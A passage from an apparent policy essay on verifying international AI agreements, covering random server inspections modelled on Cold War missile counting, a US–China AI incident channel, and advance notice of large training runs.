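Governments managed a similar problem with missile trucks. Under the 1991 START treaty, the Soviet side had to display the trucks in the open at a base when the Americans asked, so that satellites could count them. Afterwards the trucks could disperse again. Servers can be moved even though data centres can't, so inspectors might pick serial numbers at random and ask the owner to bring those servers to a neutral building. If 5% of a hidden reserve's servers had gone missing, a request for 60 would expose the loss about 95% of the time.

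This would prove that the owner still had the servers, but not what they were used for the rest of the time. The owner might also refuse, because moving them interrupts military work and someone could follow the lorry back to the site. Inspectors would learn more by visiting the site, but that would reveal its location. Scher and Thiergart see a political advantage in focusing on chips, because a rule that every data centre above a certain size must allow inspections would cover those that run governments' classified networks. When they wrote, more than 80% of data centre electricity went to work other than AI, so inspectors would also spend much of their time in irrelevant buildings.

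### The American and Chinese channel

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI. An incident channel could be useful even between governments that refuse inspections. If a training run fails or a data centre burns down, the owner can ask its rival whether it was responsible before retaliating, and the rival can deny it or explain. But a government that had carried out sabotage would deny it too, so the channel is better for clearing up accidents than for exposing attacks.

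Talking about incidents doesn't require either country to count its chips or open a building to inspectors. The telephone and teleprinter links of the Cold War didn't provide a count of weapons either. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 but didn't agree on limits for their nuclear missiles until 1972, by which time satellites could count the silos. There is no equivalent way yet to count AI computing sites that are too small for satellites to find reliably.

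As a modest next step, the United States and China could give each other advance notice of very large training runs or new underground data centres. Washington and Moscow have had a similar agreement since 1988 to warn each other of long-range missile tests, so that neither mistakes a test for an attack. A notice of computing work could state its size and purpose but not its location. The other side would have to decide how far to believe the notice, and a false one would do more harm than none if spies later found the site.
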